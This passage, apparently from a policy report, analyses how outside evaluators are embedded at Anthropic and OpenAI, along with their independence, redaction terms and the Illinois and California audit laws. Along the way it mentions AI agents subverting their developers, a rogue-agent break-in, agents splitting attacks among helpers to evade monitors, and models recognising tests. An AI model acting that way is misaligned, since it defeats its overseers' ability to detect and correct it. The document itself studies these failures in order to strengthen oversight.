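If five developers each hosted two evaluators for each of the three recommended areas, they would need 30 full-time specialists, not counting anyone who checks their work from outside. The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI used one and three people, respectively. Evaluation organisations could reassign staff who test models before release, but that would weaken another outside check. The proposal assumes that growing demand will increase the supply of evaluators and accepts periodic reviews in the meantime. Continuous assessment at every developer is therefore a goal for later years, and companies and evaluators will have to decide which systems to assess first.

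A more basic objection is that outside evaluation may help companies avoid responsibility. The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies and that the organisations doing them are not independent. If a company may proceed until somebody finds a danger, a shortage of evaluators helps it. The embedded design is open to this criticism because it gives evaluators no power to stop anything, and a clean report could be mistaken for permission. Publishing the limits of each assessment reduces that danger, but only a rule about what a company must prove before it runs its agents would put the burden of proof back on the company.

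### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years tend to become friendly with them, and may start to see problems the same way. When Congress asked the NRC for a report on its resident inspector programme at nuclear plants, it stressed that inspectors might lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant staff, and that one person might not know enough to oversee a whole plant. The NRC responded to the second concern by saying that resident inspectors carry out general inspections and that it also employs specialist inspectors.

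The commission has strict rules to keep inspectors from becoming too familiar with plant staff. Inspectors may serve at one site for up to seven years, according to EP Online's *Resident Inspectors Chosen for New Vogtle Units* (2019). They also cannot socialise with plant employees, according to a presentation on the website of Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA. AI evaluators would find the second rule hard to follow, since many come from the same small profession as the people they assess, and some used to work at the same companies.

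Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having off-site colleagues periodically review their findings. Rotation loses knowledge that takes months to build, and METR's fault with the environment variable shows how much such knowledge can matter. It can also make the company's secrets harder to protect if an evaluator's next post is at a rival. Off-site review avoids both problems if the reviewers can see all the evidence. Some of METR's own staff could not after the pilot at Anthropic.

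### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The proposal takes its minimum terms on independence from *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September 2026 from the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum is a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. The letter has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. They include two of the proposal's authors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, so the proposal's agreement with the letter is not fully independent.

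On some points, the AI Evaluator Forum goes further than the proposal. It wants companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. Evaluators would have prompt and unfiltered contact with the board, so the evaluator in the invented case could have told the directors about the queue on the first day. The forum also wants protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Companies would have a limited time to make redactions, and could make them only to protect privacy, security, public safety, customers' information or critical intellectual property interests. The intellectual property exception could become broad, because almost everything about how a company trains a model is commercially valuable.

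The forum says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or make any payment that depends on its findings. The word "other" allows an ordinary fee for the assessment. The letter does not define "significant". For example, selling a company $200,000 of software a year would provide 20% of the income of an evaluator that earns $1 million a year, but 1% for one that earns $20 million. The letter does not make clear whether either would be acceptable.

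Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's members are independent. He traces how billionaires who invested in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He does not show that these ties have changed any finding, and says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it. To judge this, he uses METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less.

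The letter gives the forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to set out such conditions in detail. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He cites METR's disclosures about its later assessment of Anthropic, in which the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. The forum could close this gap by adding a similar period and a question about job talks.

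Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The September letter does rule out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, but a rival could still hold a minority stake.

An evaluator's wish to be invited back is harder to address, because neither a cooling-off period nor a questionnaire removes it. A contract with a long minimum term, which the company could not end over an unwelcome finding, would make that wish matter less until renewal.

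## The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Within a week, Anthropic named its first evaluator, a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The companies have publicly described what the evaluators will study, but they have disclosed much less about what they will pay the evaluators, how far they control the reports, and who must act on a serious finding.

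### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment during training as well as in finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever its competitors did, and regarded it as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

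According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he also said that evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could approach employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. These terms are close to those Charnock and colleagues recommended.

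Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither man defined "employee-like" exactly, and employees of one company can have very different permissions, but most people would expect the phrase to include reading internal messages and talking to colleagues without asking first.

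### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September Anthropic announced that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised access comparable to an employee's. It also said that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that Anthropic was still working out many of the details.

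Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work but wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Neither appears to have disclosed how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture as fees.

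The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to help companies adopt its Claude models, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on them. Accenture therefore sells services built on the models that Faculty evaluates, and an unfavourable report could make those services harder to sell. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest.

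In its letter, published on the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies. A joint business group of this size would be significant on most readings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. But however careful Faculty's staff are, its parent company benefits if Claude sells well.

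As a large consultancy, Accenture can hire and train evaluators faster than most organisations in the field, and it is less likely than a small non-profit to depend on a single evaluation contract for its survival. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom. The partnership is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture may work for other developers and Anthropic may admit other evaluators.

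In September Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits, including METR, that would cover their own costs. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic was choosing between a firm with commercial ties to it and a non-profit with personal ones. It could reduce the weakness of each by using both and letting them publish separately.

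Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He also proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of future AI legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi interprets the five elements as a minimum that Amodei thinks any effective law should contain.

### The dispute over who controls the reports

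Amodei had promised evaluators freedom to publish, and within days OpenAI had said that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed, though Reuters had only one source for this.

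The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That ban would still have allowed David Rein's work in 2026, since he tested Anthropic's monitors in March and OpenAI's in July and August. Extending it to whole organisations would do more harm, because METR could no longer compare companies from the inside.

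Anthropic answered that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models operate. This partly confirms the story, since a right to approve a report is editorial control. Faculty was the first evaluator Anthropic admitted under Amodei's pledge, and if Anthropic counts it as new, Faculty may have to publish on terms that contradict the pledge.

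OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms were stricter for the test of its monitors that METR and Redwood Research had carried out that summer. Channel NewsAsia (CNA) reported on 22 October that the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI also had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises, so at least one of the measures under discussion was already in use.

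The power to redact a report can differ little from the power to approve it. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor missed 30 of 100 test attacks because agents split each attack among several helpers. The company could call the number confidential because attackers would like to know it, and the method confidential because they could copy it. The public might then read only that the evaluator "found weaknesses in the monitor". The company would not have rejected the finding, but outsiders could not tell whether the fault was serious or trivial.

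Existing contracts give companies this kind of power. One that Reuters saw lets a developer keep confidential information out of an evaluation firm's reports. Someone with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information a reader needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as vital intellectual property. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, thinks evaluators know, even if nobody tells them, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

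### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, during these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. By his account, OpenAI put nothing in writing and didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning.

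Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

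OpenAI responded in a statement on 9 October, saying that an investigation had found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length.

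OpenAI says the employees mishandled sensitive information, and two of them say OpenAI objected to their contact with outsiders. The disagreement may be only about whether the employees were allowed to share particular facts with evaluators. The public can't judge this because OpenAI has not published its evidence.

The effect on the remaining staff may matter more to the evaluators than who was right. An employee who doesn't know what a colleague did wrong will find it safest to tell outsiders as little as possible. Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". A company could reduce this fear by telling its staff in writing what they may share with an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

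### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, assessors would have some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September. thezvi, who gives the terms in detail, notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

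Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the largest known team. Its six members will work within OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that comes to about 500 working days, compared with the total of 18 that METR's three investigators had on site after the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators who test a model before its release often get far less time. NPR reported that the non-profit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra and received four. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

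METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. METR can sample records of the model's attempts, records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring, and checkpoints from that run. Within those limits, METR will choose its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

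OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study of one training run is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, and there may be many. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A study of one training run would not explain an incident caused by a faulty sandbox or an ignored alert.

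A second METR assessment would test OpenAI's agent monitors more broadly than the summer exercise did. In November, METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement on this assessment and had not settled its scope. It was therefore the least certain of the assessments OpenAI had planned, although it would examine most directly whether the monitors work.

Transluce, the non-profit that chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, has six weeks to examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It will judge how good the tests are and what they leave out. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect release decisions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have no other way to examine those models, so the public may learn least about them.

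Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes its answers. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and their results are mainly for OpenAI's research staff. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, which is fair, since Goodfire's job is mainly to help OpenAI improve its models. The work could still make them safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but helping a company fix a training run is different from judging for the public whether the run was safe.

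### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. For the first stage, OpenAI will supply selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of training interventions, the monitoring systems, and the behaviour those systems flagged. The intervention records may be especially useful because they could show whether training put pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic had to correct its answer to METR on this point in 2025.

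A good result on the second claim is weak evidence if the models recognise the tests. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they don't believe they are being watched. Evidence from real internal use avoids part of this problem, which makes the third claim important.

But the third claim depends on the fourth, because a search that finds no attempts is reassuring only if it would have found one. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a model has attempted subversion during internal use, and *d* the probability that the search would reveal such an attempt. If the search finds nothing and raises no false alarms, the remaining probability of an attempt is

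*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose that *p* is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Chance that the search would reveal an attempt | Probability of an attempt after the search finds nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

In the last row, the search has hardly changed anything. *d* also depends on more than detectable reasoning, because Apollo can't find an attempt that left no record. In the summer, between 6% and 25% of OpenAI's internal traffic from its more capable models was not eligible for monitoring. If a quarter of the attempts took place in such traffic and left no other record, *d* could not exceed 75% even with perfectly legible reasoning. Apollo would need to know what OpenAI monitors now, as well as what the monitors have flagged.

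### Redaction, attestation and talking to staff

Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes, includes unusually detailed terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it could not assess. METR and Redwood had weaker publication terms in the summer.

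Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees. It must first establish the fact independently or obtain a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for ten days because it raised too many false alarms. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, report it based on those records. If the records were unclear, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to the dates. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish the refusal. Readers would know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something about its monitoring, but they might never learn about the ten days.

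The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeat a rumour. But it lets OpenAI keep a true and important fact out of the report if the only evidence for it is what people remember.

The example also assumes that Apollo was free to talk to the engineer, but OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee could therefore not report a problem to them in confidence. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed employees in a dispute over contact with outsiders. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to obtain statements about what they learn informally.

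### Whether this is employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. None of the four has access to Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. An evaluator reading those discussions before the Hugging Face break-in might have noticed that the warning about the agents' message board had not reached the leaders responsible for incidents.

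Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some such control is unavoidable, since no company would give unvetted outsiders its source code. A better test of independence is whether OpenAI must explain why it rejects a person or a request, and whether the assessor may publish the explanation.

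All three former employees see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given what Altman had promised.

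OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. Anthropic had also pointed out the lack of a standard, and both companies are right about that. But OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know what its own employees can see, and Altman himself had chosen employees as the comparison.

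The agreements still improve on most earlier outside testing. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's part extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. A more serious gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi observes. Amodei had put that task first when he described what embedded evaluators were for.

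In the comparison below, "not reported" marks terms that neither the companies' statements nor press coverage appear to have disclosed.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Access | Payment | Publication | Escalation of serious findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Comparable to an employee's; details unsettled in October | Anthropic pays; fee not reported | Unsettled in October; Anthropic reserves approval of reports by firms new to it | Evaluators can report incidents; recipient not reported |
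| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; approved staff | Not reported | Two reports; OpenAI may seek redactions, but not only because a finding is unfavourable | Not reported |
| METR at OpenAI | Misalignment in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitor assessment not yet settled | Checkpoints, records of attempts and monitoring records from that run | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Not reported |
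| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results, safety-case documents and approved staff | Not reported | After redaction; no results on internal-only models | Not reported |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | "Deep access", not defined | Not reported | Some findings as the work progresses | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

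The last column has the fewest entries, even though the Forum had asked for direct contact with the board. If the contracts don't provide for that contact, Apollo could discover in its first week that a monitor had stopped working and be able to tell only the people at OpenAI it deals with every day.

### How evaluators pay for their work

METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation and says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. It also assessed the model Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Although the work was unpaid, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the assessment. METR approved the final text.

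METR also disclosed in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since introduced a policy for weighing the skills it needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, who helped review DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A rule against every personal tie might leave nobody qualified to do the work.

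Goodfire has a different tie to OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI could make another offer, and the possibility of a sale gives Goodfire a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied. The Forum's condition on ownership would not cover this, because OpenAI does not own Goodfire.

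Pooled or government funding of the kind Anthropic favours would let an evaluator refuse poor terms without losing its income, but the evaluator would still lose the access it needs to do the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks only a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be would change that.

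## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a trial in Gujarat and the new audit rules

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that these audits were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial of different terms for the auditors. Auditors under the new terms were much more truthful, and the factories they audited polluted less. Illinois and California have since passed laws on auditing AI companies, but neither state has adopted the changes tested in Gujarat.

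### How the Gujarat audits failed

Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The system had safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific or engineering degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false readings.

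Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At the lower price, auditors were often not taking all the samples. A factory could shop for a lenient firm, and a firm that reported high readings risked losing the client. The regulator assumed that the reports were wrong and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

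The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
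- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated a sample of readings at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was there:

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to repeat measurements | Difference |
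| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | about 85% | about 56% | 29 points |
| New system | about 67% | about 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention. For airborne dust, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

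Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories that could no longer choose, pay or drop them. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' terms, not from recruiting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the comparison group. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. The difference falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

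The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise detectably. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that factories reduced their pollution where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

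The researchers tested the four changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. And if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient.

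### What carries over to AI companies

The trial suggests four questions to ask about any audit rule: who chooses the auditor, who pays, who checks the auditor's work, and who sees the result. These questions also apply to AI evaluators because many face a similar conflict of interest. Since the same audit firms reported differently under different terms, there is also reason to judge evaluators by their contracts as well as their reputations.

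The repeat measurements are harder to copy for AI agents. An engineer who returned to a factory ten days later could sample the same pipe with the same equipment, but nobody can measure an AI agent's intent this way. METR and OpenAI had access to much of the same record of the Hugging Face break-in and still disagreed about what most of the agents were trying to do. If a regulator paid evaluators according to how closely a second evaluator agreed with them on such a question, it would reward them for guessing the second evaluator's opinion.

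Several facts about a monitoring system can be measured again, including its coverage, the share of a fixed set of test attacks that it catches, and whether an alert reached someone who could act on it. The company would have to keep the relevant logs and a copy of the monitor as it was during the audit, because these systems change quickly. OpenAI was changing its monitoring system while METR and Redwood Research studied it.

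A second team could repeat only some of the tests. Suppose an auditor reports that a company passed 30 tests when it failed five of them. If another team repeats six tests chosen at random, it has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the five. A discrepancy wouldn't prove dishonesty, though. The evaluators at OpenAI could give only a wide range for its monitoring coverage, so two careful auditors could report quite different figures.

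Random assignment also raises practical problems. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and an engineer could learn what mattered about a textile plant in a day. An AI company's systems take much longer to understand, and many of the people qualified to examine them have worked at the company or one of its rivals. After excluding people with those conflicts, a regulator might have only one or two evaluators to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where it is costly to learn a client's business.

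The most important difference between the Gujarat trial and AI audits is who sets the standard. The government set the pollution limits that Gujarat's factories had to meet, but an AI developer usually writes its own safety framework, the document that describes which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. If the framework is weak, the public will learn very little from an audit against it, even if the auditor is honest and the report is accurate.

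### Illinois: a compulsory yearly audit

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

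The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law covers any such developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever its offices are.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Act's audit requirements. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act every year and assess its internal controls for compliance. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

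In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The auditor must be independent, but even one with no other ties to the company may want to be hired again next year, which gives it the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had.

The duties that Levi and colleagues describe also don't require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's tests, so an error would probably be discovered only if something went wrong later. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, so officials could compare the incident with the latest audit. Developers must also keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years. The prospect of that comparison gives auditors some reason to be careful, but it depends on somebody noticing the incident.

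The Illinois rules are strongest on disclosure. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. A company could not keep an unfavourable audit secret, though how much readers learn will depend on the redactions. Anthropic, by contrast, could have withheld METR's review of its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

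### Whether an Illinois auditor would test the monitors

SB 315 covers agents that a company uses only internally. A developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, according to LegiScan. Clark Hill, another law firm, reports that developers must also send the state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An auditor who checks compliance with the Act would therefore have to consider whether the company had met these duties.

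That is a narrower task than finding out whether the company's monitors work. In Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the firm's lawyers see a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes are "actually operating as intended". This may prove true of some audits, but it depends on what the company intended. Consider three promises that a developer could make in its framework (the wording is invented):

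| Promise in the framework | What an auditor would have to check |
| --- | --- |
| "We use automated monitoring where appropriate." | That some monitoring exists |
| "We monitor at least 99% of internal agent activity." | The company's records of agent activity, including any that the monitors never received |
| "Our monitors catch at least 90% of test attacks that outsiders have devised." | The monitors' performance against new attacks |

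A company whose monitors cover 60% of agent activity could pass an audit of the first promise, while one whose monitors cover 98% would fail an audit of the second. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague promises. Each company must publish its framework and explain any material change within 30 days, so the public would see it replace a precise promise with a vague one. That puts some pressure on companies to leave precise promises in place, but it doesn't affect a company that never made one.

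The Act's definition of catastrophic risk could also leave out early warnings. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed ways this could happen include a model evading its developer's control, which fits rogue agents well. But a company could reasonably conclude that an early warning such as the agents' message board at OpenAI falls far short of that threshold.

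Penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, these sums are 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies. In Gujarat, only the factories that faced severe penalties cut their pollution. A developer may care more about the embarrassment of a published violation than about the fine, but Illinois would then be relying on the public to read and understand the audits.

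### California: standards for auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026 California's governor approved two laws about auditors. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the first, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The final text expressly does not require any company to have an assessment (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

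SB 813 instead requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. These auditors may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company they assess, but the payment may not depend on the results, and they must reach their conclusions free of the company's control. The state must create procedures for suspending or removing an organisation over conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

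This is a stronger check on the auditor than Illinois provides, although it still does not include repeat tests. SB 813 is much weaker on publication. Each designated organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but it need not report what it found at any company.

The law may still encourage companies to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, a court may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This gives careful companies some reason to pay for an audit, but it also gives careless companies more reason to choose a lenient auditor, much as Gujarat's penalties gave companies a reason to buy false reports.

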